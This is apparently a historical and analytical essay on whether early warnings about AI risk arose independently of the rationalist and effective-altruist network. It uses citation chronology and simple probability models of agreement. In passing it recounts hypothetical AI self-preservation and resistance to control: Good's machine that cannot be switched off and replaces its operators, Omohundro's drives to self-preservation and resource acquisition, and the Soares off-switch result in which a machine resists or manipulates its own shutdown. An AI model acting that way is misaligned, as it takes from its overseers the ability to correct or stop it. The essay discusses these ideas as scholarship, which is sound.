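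This is good evidence of a shared agenda, and it makes it hard to describe early longtermists as opponents of technology. It is much weaker evidence that the agenda was deliberately disguised. Calling it a Trojan horse implies that people knew what was hidden inside, but Karnofsky, who later funded AI safety, began as a sceptic of the Singularity Institute. Gleiberman acknowledges in a footnote that effective altruists hold diverse views and says she is describing the predominant one.

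Gleiberman treats the shift from Extropian optimism to fear of extinction as a new justification for an old programme. Apolline Taillandier, an academic who studies transhumanism, commented on an earlier version of Gleiberman's paper. The chronology in Taillandier's later work with Stephens and Vanderslott does not fit easily with Gleiberman's. If the programme had been there from the beginning, it should not have taken about six years to win over the movement's largest funder.

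Gleiberman says that many people, herself included, are concerned about dangerous new technologies, but that Bostrom and his followers reach that concern by different reasoning. They fear losing trillions of future lives, but people can campaign against nuclear weapons without that reason. Her distinction matters a great deal for claims of independence from the network because, on her account, people can share the concern without sharing the network's particular argument for it.

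### Drawing the edge around what people do

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors rely less on ancestry. Their 2024 paper describes an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study its online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who clearly belongs to the community but has never claimed a label. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends spare evenings reading safety papers on the forums.

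The description suits the 2020s well because it reflects how people now come to worry about AI risk, but it is harder to apply to the disputed cases. Ahmed and her co-authors say the community began to form in the early 2000s, and by 2001 there was a forum (SL4), a forecast by Bostrom and a design for friendly AI by Yudkowsky. But the kind of career advice they describe began only in 2011, with High Impact Careers. They don't say how many of the four practices a group needs to count as a community.

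Journalists have noticed the same separateness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

An argument can easily shift from one edge to another partway through. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, takes its lineage of AI safety from Gebru and Torres and its description of the community from Ahmed. For the measurements, however, Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by subject. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it central.

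These are striking figures about what safety researchers publish, but they cannot establish Silva and Oduro's claim that the neglect of race comes from the community's intellectual roots. Papers on interpreting neural networks are counted as safety research even when the people who wrote them have no tie to any of the seven ideologies.

The edge can also be drawn by the aim of the research, without considering community. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find the view appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk. This definition would include researchers on racial bias, and arguably Norbert Wiener in 1960. It is a sensible way to define a field, but a historian can't use it to trace who got the worry from whom.

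In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) describes an "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He writes that its boundaries are so porous that arguments about membership "rapidly become scholastic". He counts people who have been shaped by a recognisable set of ideas and methods and who act on it.

Rao is right that there is no formal membership, but he still draws a boundary that leaves him outside. His blog began at about the same time as Overcoming Bias, shared many of its readers and published guest posts by rationalists. In 2014 Scott Alexander put it on a map of the rationalist world, labelled "postrationalist". Judged by participation, Rao would be at least a borderline case, but his boundary excludes him because he rejects the ideas.

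Rao's test is close to what a historian of AI risk wants, since being formed by a set of ideas is a kind of intellectual descent. That formation is hard to recognise from the outside. One sign he mentions is a habit of stating uncertainty as a number without questioning the underlying model, but an actuary might do the same. Without a letter or memoir to show where someone learned to think this way, a historian can only judge by resemblance.

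### Histories with many beginnings

Some insiders have described a history with no central group. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Yudkowsky on AI safety, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, writing on LessWrong as lukeprog (2012). His thirteen entries run from 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler called for war to the death against machines, to 1993. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas grew and changed as they "passed from mind to mind", rather than coming from a few great men.

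Several arguments that seem to belong to the network turn out to be older:

- In 1970 I. J. Good explained why people could not rely on switching off a very intelligent machine. It might recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and then replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation, and proposed an association to study the subject.
- In 1982 Good suggested building such a machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted in 1998.
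- In 1988 Moravec argued that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that people should rush towards them anyway, because a more capable culture can better survive viruses, asteroids and other dangers. Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology has much the same shape.

Eleven of the thirteen entries date from before 1988, so they fall outside the network wherever its edge is drawn. They don't count as eleven independent discoveries, because three are by Good and several rest on plays or novels, whose writers may have been more interested in a good plot than afraid of machines.

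The timeline's design is a bigger problem. Muehlhauser listed ideas only when they were new, so a second person who reached the same idea independently appears, if at all, in a "see also" note beside people who simply copied it. The timeline's closest example of a double discovery is from 1966, when Dennis Feltham Jones published a novel about rival superpowers racing to build superintelligent computers and another writer, Cade, argued that such a race would happen. The entry doesn't show whether either knew of the other's work.

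The chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history into three eras. The first is speculative and includes Turing, Good, the mathematician John von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil. The second begins in 2000, when researchers started using decision theory and probability to reason about what advanced AI would do. The third follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning, and includes much more experimental work.

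The chapter gives the worry many early sources, but for the middle era it concentrates on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which puts its boundary very close to the middle edge. It goes from Vinge and Kurzweil to Yudkowsky's institute without discussing the Extropians' list, so a reader could easily assume that Yudkowsky and Bostrom arrived at the worry independently.

Gleiberman treats the change as rebranding, while Burden presents it as intellectual progress. The chapter says it is unclear exactly when the Singularity Institute turned from hastening advanced AI to making it safe. Both readings fit a change of public position, and only private letters or drafts from those years could show what Yudkowsky was thinking.

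Critics do not always name a single origin either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses Ahmed's account of the community's culture, but traces the fear of dominant machines to Wiener's 1960 essay.

### Can co-authorship reveal the edge?

All these authors chose their examples by hand. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure a boundary instead. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed.

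They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. To test whether chance could produce this, they shuffled the field labels and, separately, rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Neither produced as much separation. Through chains of at most five co-author links, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

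The divide seems real, but some of the supporting claims are weaker than Roytburg and Miller suggest. They stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration has nothing to do with safety or ethics. They also call the links fragile because the top 1% lie on none of these paths once the hundred best-connected authors are removed, but the figure also drops to zero in both random versions. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records, which makes the two camps look less separate than the headline number does.

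None of this can show where the edge was in 2000. The papers start twenty years too late, and the authors note that they exclude the earlier work that shaped both communities. They also exclude journals, preprints and blogs, so a study of the same kind for 1996 to 2003 would miss the Extropians' list, SL4 and *Existential Risks*, which are nearly all the evidence about who influenced whom.

Even with older papers, co-authorship would be the wrong tie to measure, because it records collaboration and, as Roytburg and Miller say, does not capture influence through reading. They also compare safety with ethics, so a safety researcher who has never met an effective altruist is grouped with Yudkowsky. The paper says that AI safety began with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but that claim comes from its background reading, not from the co-authorship network.

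### What the authors wanted an edge for

| Account | Where it starts | Main test | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthdig | Late 1980s | Links to more than one ideology | To name and criticise the worldview behind AGI |
| Gleiberman | 1980s | Shared goals and descent | To trace how transhumanism became mainstream |
| Ahmed and co-authors | Early 2000s | Shared practices | To help people evaluate the community's claims |
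| Rao | 2006–07 | Formation by a set of ideas | To check a growing power |
| Muehlhauser | 1863 | First statement of an idea | To reduce hero worship, among other things |
| Burden | Turing | Contribution to the field's ideas | To show speculation becoming a discipline |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020 | Keywords and co-authorship | To bring safety and ethics together |

Each writer's purpose largely explains where they draw the edge. Torres, who took part in the movement for a decade and now considers it dangerous, wants to explain who has power over AI, so the bundle has to include Musk and Altman. Rao also wants to limit present influence and has little use for a founding date. Burden leaves out a quarrelsome mailing list, which would add little to a history of how a field became academic. Roytburg and Miller want two fields to work together, so they need a boundary with exactly two sides.

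Defenders also draw the edge to suit their aims. Brennan distinguishes between beliefs to protect people from blame for views they do not hold, while Hughes, who wants to rescue a left-wing transhumanism, distinguishes between political positions.

A writer can reasonably draw the edge to suit a purpose, since a map of influence has to include influential people. But that edge may mislead readers who use it to answer a different question. The TESCREAL bundle was meant to explain why companies are racing to create AGI, not to determine whether Bill Joy or Richard Posner was independent of the network.

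Muehlhauser came closest to that other question. When Wei Dai told him that the timeline was probably not worth the time, Muehlhauser replied that history could help people predict how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. But his timeline stopped at 1993, just before the disputed cases become interesting, and he referred readers to the Extropians' list archive for later years.

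## Which claims of independence survive each choice of edge?

When people say that a thinker came to worry about AI independently of the network, they may mean any of four things:

- Independence of source means that the thinker did not learn the idea from anyone in the network.
- Independence of company means that the thinker had no social tie to the network, such as a friend, a colleague or a mailing list in common.
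- Independence of money means that nobody in the network paid for the thinker's work.
- Independence of evidence means that the thinker's agreement adds information about the danger, beyond what the other worried people had already supplied.

Only independence of evidence bears directly on whether to believe a warning. Social and financial ties are easier to check, because jobs and grants leave records, but they can mislead in both directions. Robin Hanson has associated with the network for decades and accepted its money in 2016. His doubts about AI risk are still informative, because it would have been easier for him to agree with his friends.

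People with no ties at all can also hold opinions that depend on one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Even if the jurors never speak to one another, the weather is a common cause of their opinions. If one votes to acquit, the day was probably sunny, so the others probably leaned the same way. In the history of AI risk, a common cause is more likely to be a book that several people read.

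### Members who worried first, and outsiders who learned from members

Whether someone belongs to the network and where that person got the worry are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Got the worry from the network | Got the worry elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the network | The early SL4 subscriber whom Yudkowsky persuaded | Eric Drexler, who wrote about dangerous machines in 1986 |
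| Never joined | A reader who takes the worry from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and never meets anyone involved | Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964 |

Drexler is the most instructive case. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at an effective-altruist conference, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up the ideas, but he took almost three decades to do it. By then he worked across the hall from Bostrom and had given much the same talk to Bay Area rationalists. The effective-altruist forum's page *Eric Drexler* lists a 2018 paper he wrote with Sandberg and Ord and a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute.

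At first the influence ran from Drexler to the network, whose founders were reading him in the 1990s. A critic who looked only at those later years would mistake him for a product of it. His views also differ too much from those of many of his colleagues to have been merely copied from Bostrom. They tend to picture a superintelligence as a single agent with goals of its own, whereas Drexler expects a growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited task in a limited time. He worries more about the people who will use these services than about the machines.

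Burden names Bill Gates among the people who praised *Superintelligence*. Gates is outside the network on any sensible choice of edge, but if he got his worry about AI from Bostrom, he didn't reach it independently.

### Nine people and three edges

Nine people are often cited as evidence that worry about AI risk did not start with the network. The fairest way to judge these cases is to compare the date of each person's first warning with that of their first known contact with the network.

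Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which he adapted for *Science* the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that a machine that learns to play checkers could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He concluded that such machines had already escaped their makers' complete control. His main fear was speed. A machine may act so quickly that people do not understand what it is doing until it is too late to turn it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. (Bostrom's paperclip factory, 43 years later, is the same mistake on a larger scale.)

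I. J. Good warned about intelligent machines in 1959, though people usually date his warning to 1965. The timeline by lukeprog quotes a 1959 paper in which Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought it might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He was hardly calling for a halt, since *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

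Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so he also came before every edge. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. AI is a small part of that book, and any influence probably ran from Leslie to Bostrom. Bostrom called the book "excellent" in 2002 and also cited Leslie's 1989 article on the risk of extinction. Bill Joy's article appeared in April 2000.

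The other four are computer scientists whose warnings came after the rationalists had a blog:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed the dangers at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. He had already argued with Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI on his own blog in September 2006, two months before Overcoming Bias began.
- Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that almost any goal-seeking machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for discussing the ideas.
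- Stuart Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded in the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995. The third edition, dated 2010, cited Yudkowsky. Russell's best-known early warning is a newspaper article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in 2014.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He had talked about superintelligence with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015.

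The verdicts below concern independence of source. "Yes" means nothing suggests the person got the worry from anyone inside the chosen edge. "Doubtful" means the person had dealt with people inside it, or knew their work, before giving the warning, but it doesn't mean the person copied them.

| Person | First dated warning | Best-documented contact | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
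| Norbert Wiener | December 1959 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I. J. Good | 1959, then 1965 | Bostrom and others quoted him later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eric Drexler | 1986 | Worked beside Bostrom by 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| John Leslie | 1996 | Commented on a draft of *Existential Risks* | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Bill Joy | April 2000 | Heard Kurzweil in 1998; talked with Bostrom by 2002 | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
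| Shane Legg | 2008 | Blogged about Friendly AI in 2006 | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Steve Omohundro | 2008 | Thanked Yudkowsky in the paper | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Stuart Russell | 2014 | Cited Yudkowsky in the 2010 textbook | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | Talked with Bostrom in 2015 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The choice of edge substantially affects only two of the nine claims. Joy counts as independent unless the edge includes the transhumanists, in which case his independence depends on whether Kurzweil and Moravec count as part of their movement. Legg's status already changes at the middle edge, which includes the Singularity Institute, because he was responding to its founder. He cannot have learned of Friendly AI from the rationalist blogs, because he knew about it before they existed. Leslie's independence is slightly less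 certain on the wide edge, because the Extropians were already active when he wrote, though he has no known tie to them.

The other verdicts are the same under all three edges because of their dates. Nobody could have learned anything from the network before 1988, when even its widest version begins. After November 2006, a wider edge changes little because Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the two members outsiders were most likely to read or meet, were both writing for Overcoming Bias and so are inside all three edges. The choice of edge therefore matters mainly for the 18 years in between.

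Whether Russell was independent depends on which of his texts counts as a warning. If the question he asked in 1995 is enough, he was independent under the narrow and middle edges, and probably under the wide one too. If a warning has to say that the danger is serious, his first came in 2014, when he already knew the network's arguments. Open Philanthropy began funding his research centre at Berkeley in 2016, two years after his article with Hawking, so the grant cannot explain why he first spoke up, though it might make it harder for him to change his mind.

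Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in a 2016 article he wrote with Allan Dafoe. People on both sides of the argument about the network have credited Wiener too. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, posted on LessWrong in 2013, Jonah Sinick was struck by how much of the essay overlapped with the site's own discussions and with Yudkowsky's work. The critical article in Tech Policy Press starts its history of AI safety with the same essay. Good's 1965 paper has been just as widely useful, to Bostrom and to people who never met him. Wiener and Good are therefore the safest examples of independence, but also the most likely common causes of everyone else's opinions.

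Later testimony about who influenced whom is weaker evidence than a dated text, because people who warned about AI, like scientists, have reasons to remember their own work as original. The sociologist Robert Merton studied scientists who made the same discovery separately, and found that they cared about priority much more than they admitted. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he suggested as a rule of thumb that when a biography says a scientist didn't care who came first, it will probably describe a priority dispute a few pages later. The surgeon William Halsted's biographer called him indifferent to priority, then some twenty pages later printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by about six years.

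### What agreement is worth

A simple model shows why independence of evidence matters so much. Suppose that people who think about AI on their own voice concern with probability p if the danger is real and q if it is not. One person speaks first. Each later person copies the first with probability c, and otherwise thinks the matter through alone. If all n people voice concern, the likelihood ratio is

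(p / q) × ((c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)q))ⁿ⁻¹

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this agreement is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds that the danger is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

The first factor, p/q, is what the first speaker contributes, and the second is what each later speaker adds. A later person voices concern either by copying, with probability c whether or not the danger is real, or by thinking alone and becoming worried, with probability (1 − c)p if the danger is real and (1 − c)q if it isn't. As c grows, the top and bottom of the second fraction get closer together, so later speakers add less.

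The table assumes p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and three worried people. Its last column also assumes a reader who gave the danger a 10% chance before hearing from any of them.

| Chance of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 75% |
| 0.5 | about 5.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

With c = 1, three people count as one. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about voting, where a majority that blindly follows one opinion leader is no more likely to be right than the leader.

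These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows p or q for a danger like this one. The network's edge does not appear in the formula, and it matters only because people inside the same network may be more likely to copy one another, which raises c. An outsider who accepted everything in *Superintelligence* on Bostrom's authority has a higher c than an insider who worked through the argument and could have rejected it.

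The value of c can also vary from person to person. Someone who copies nine times in ten multiplies the ratio by only about 1.04, while someone who always thinks alone multiplies it by 3, so about 26 such copiers add as much as one independent thinker. One well-documented outsider from the 1960s can therefore matter more to the argument than a long list of signatures from the 2020s.

In this model, a later person who is not worried cannot have copied the first speaker, so their dissent counts in full whatever the value of c. With the same p and q, each dissenter halves the ratio. If c is 0.5, three worried people and one dissenter give a ratio of about 2.7, slightly less than the first worried person gives alone. Hanson's doubts should therefore carry more weight than one more agreement from someone who had read the same blog, at least if his reasons hold up.

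The table of nine contains no dissenters, because people compile such lists by looking for warnings. Merton noticed the same gap in histories of discovery. Historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. For AI risk, the missing people are those who considered the argument and were not persuaded, some of whom left records. Kurzweil expected machines to surpass people and was optimistic about controlling them. The astronomer Martin Rees, by Burden's account, placed Kurzweil and Vinge on the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. A fair count would include Kurzweil and Rees, as well as any computer scientists who read Good in 1965 and were not persuaded, though nobody has a list of them.

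### When the same evidence misleads everyone

Even complete independence does not guarantee that a large majority is right. Under Condorcet's classic jury theorem, if each of three jurors is right 60% of the time and they judge separately, a majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with enough jurors the majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem rarely describes real groups, because people share evidence, and shared evidence is sometimes misleading. In their example, a team of doctors all rely on one pregnancy test that has given a false negative, so adding more doctors only makes the wrong majority bigger.

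They therefore divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence points people towards the truth, and hard ones, where it points them away. In their version of the theorem, the chance that a large group is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose 70% of problems are easy, and each person is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones. One person is then right 54% of the time and a very large group about 70% of the time, so agreement helps but still leaves the group well short of certainty.

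Until recently, AI risk was probably a hard problem in this sense. Wiener could watch a machine play checkers, but nobody in 1996 or 2003 could examine a superintelligence. People reasoned from comparisons, such as a genie who grants wishes too literally, and from assumptions about how a very intelligent machine would behave. If those were misleading, ten honest thinkers who had never met could all have made the same mistake, and treating their conclusions as independent would have overstated the evidence.

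Hinton's case is stronger here than his row in the table suggests. When he talked with Bostrom in 2015, he did not expect superintelligence before 2070. By 2023 he thought it could come much sooner, because large language models had convinced him that digital minds may learn better than brains do. Many copies of the same model can learn different things and then share them all at once, which people cannot do. Hinton does poorly on independence of source, since he had heard the worry from a leading member of the network. But he does well on independence of evidence, because much of his reason for alarm was new and came from systems he understood better than Bostrom did.

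Omohundro's case is similar. He knew Yudkowsky, so he may not have come to the subject independently. But he did more than agree with existing concerns. His argument about self-preservation and resources gave a new and clearer reason for worry, and Bostrom later built on it.

### Shared books without a shared network

Independence of source is also rarer than it looks from the table, because people can depend on the same text without belonging to the same circle. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", as lukeprog quotes him. That is Good's opening sentence from 1965 with "may" added. Lukasiewicz then added that the machine might take over and make people redundant. Histories list him as a separate early voice, and he was outside the network wherever the edge is drawn, but he plainly had Good's sentence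 in mind.

Vinge passed the same material on to far more people in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his prediction of an intelligence explosion. Someone who read Vinge in 1993 and someone who read Good in 1965 could reach the same conclusion without knowing of each other. In the model, both would have some chance of copying, though they had no friends, employers or donors in common.

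The pioneers also drew on an earlier source, Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to dominate people. Wiener wrote of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler", and Alan Turing mentioned Butler when he said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. So even the three men most obviously outside the network had some contact with one another's ideas.

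Merton argued that scientists who make the same discovery separately are never truly isolated, because they are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". He called the solitary scientist a figment. If independence required having read nothing relevant, historians would find no independent discoveries in AI or any other field. The useful standard is whether the thinker did a substantial part of the reasoning alone.

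By that standard, Wiener and Good plausibly reached their conclusions independently. Both gave their warnings in 1959, but for different reasons. Wiener thought that machines could become dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, by acting faster than people can follow. Good's argument depended on machines that design better machines. If both had copied a common source, their reasons would probably have been more alike.

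Merton's work gives some support to the claim that others would have come to worry about AI risk without the network. A blog post about him, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, explains his hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that the ones made only once need special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later rediscovered them. If the same is true of ideas about AI, then once computers existed, several people were bound to ask what would happen when computers became cleverer than their makers, and it would be odd if those people all belonged to one circle.

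The comparison has two weaknesses. Other scientists could test Cavendish's results, but for decades nobody could test a prediction about superintelligence. Merton also allowed that people sometimes arrive at errors independently. Repeated discovery makes it less likely that the worry is one writer's eccentricity, but it shows only that people in similar circumstances can easily reach the idea, whether or not it is true.

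Merton also explains why the same warning kept appearing. A discovery can get lost in the mass of published work until someone makes it again. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the problem of aligning very intelligent machines' goals with people's goals in a book published in 1979. Few people took it up. Clemmensen and Bostrom described similar dangers on the Extropians' list in 1996, and this time the people who heard the idea went on to found institutes.

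### Arguments that people can check

So far this section has treated warnings as testimony, where the only evidence is that someone is worried. A reader who can follow the argument behind a warning can judge it without relying on testimony. Omohundro argues, for example, that a machine cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, and whether that is true does not depend on who his friends were.

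Some of the network's arguments are precise enough to check in this way. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine with an off switch. If the machine values being shut down less than carrying on, it will resist. If it values being shut down more, it will try to make people press the switch. If its makers balance the two values exactly, it will take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. Whether a proof is valid does not depend on whether the people who wrote it share a house or an employer. A critic has to find a mistake in it or show that real machines do not fit its assumptions.

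Drexler reports an objection of that second kind from inside the circle. When Drexler presented his ideas at DeepMind in 2017, Legg remarked that the usual stories assume "superintelligence without common sense". Drexler agreed that this is strange, since a machine able to outwit everyone could presumably also predict which outcomes people would hate. Defenders of the stories would answer that predicting what people want is different from wanting it. Readers can judge Legg's point without knowing where he belongs in the network.

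Independence matters more when a claim is hard to check. There is no proof that the chance of catastrophe is 10% rather than 1%, or that superintelligence will arrive in five years rather than fifty. Outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of people who have thought about such questions for longer, so it matters a great deal whether ten forecasters each made their own forecast or repeated a single one. A critic of the network can fairly discount its members' agreement about probabilities and dates, but cannot use their friendships to dismiss an argument that anyone can read.

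### The edge that takes in everyone

A critic who wants to show that all the worry comes from one network can always make the network bigger. Kurzweil and Moravec alarmed Joy, so the critic adds the authors whom transhumanists admired. Vinge was one of those authors and quoted Good at length, so the critic adds Good. Good had worked with Turing, and Turing mentioned Butler. Each step looks about as reasonable as the one before, and after four or five of them the network includes Butler, who wrote in 1863.

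By this point the claim is circular, because worry alone is enough to place someone inside the network. It would be just as true if the danger were real and a thousand people had discovered it separately. It also no longer matches the original accusation that a small group of friends, lovers and colleagues had talked one another into a belief, since Butler, Wiener and Hinton were never such a group.

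The claim that every later worry descends from the same few texts is close to the circular one, but it is respectable. A critic can support it with documents, such as Vinge's quotation from Good or Lukasiewicz's borrowed sentence, and a single worried person who had read none of these texts would count against it. But people can take an idea from a text without accepting its conclusion. Kurzweil knew the idea of self-improving machines as well as Vinge did, and he was hopeful. To avoid circularity, anyone who proposes an edge should be able to describe a worried person who would fall outside it.

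Defenders of the worry can cheat in the opposite direction by making the network smaller. If the network is defined narrowly, Clemmensen, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all voiced concern before it existed, so a defender could present them as three independent discoverers. But all three had discussed superintelligence on the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Moving the edge changes how many of them count as outsiders, but it doesn't change c, which depends on what they read and heard from one another.
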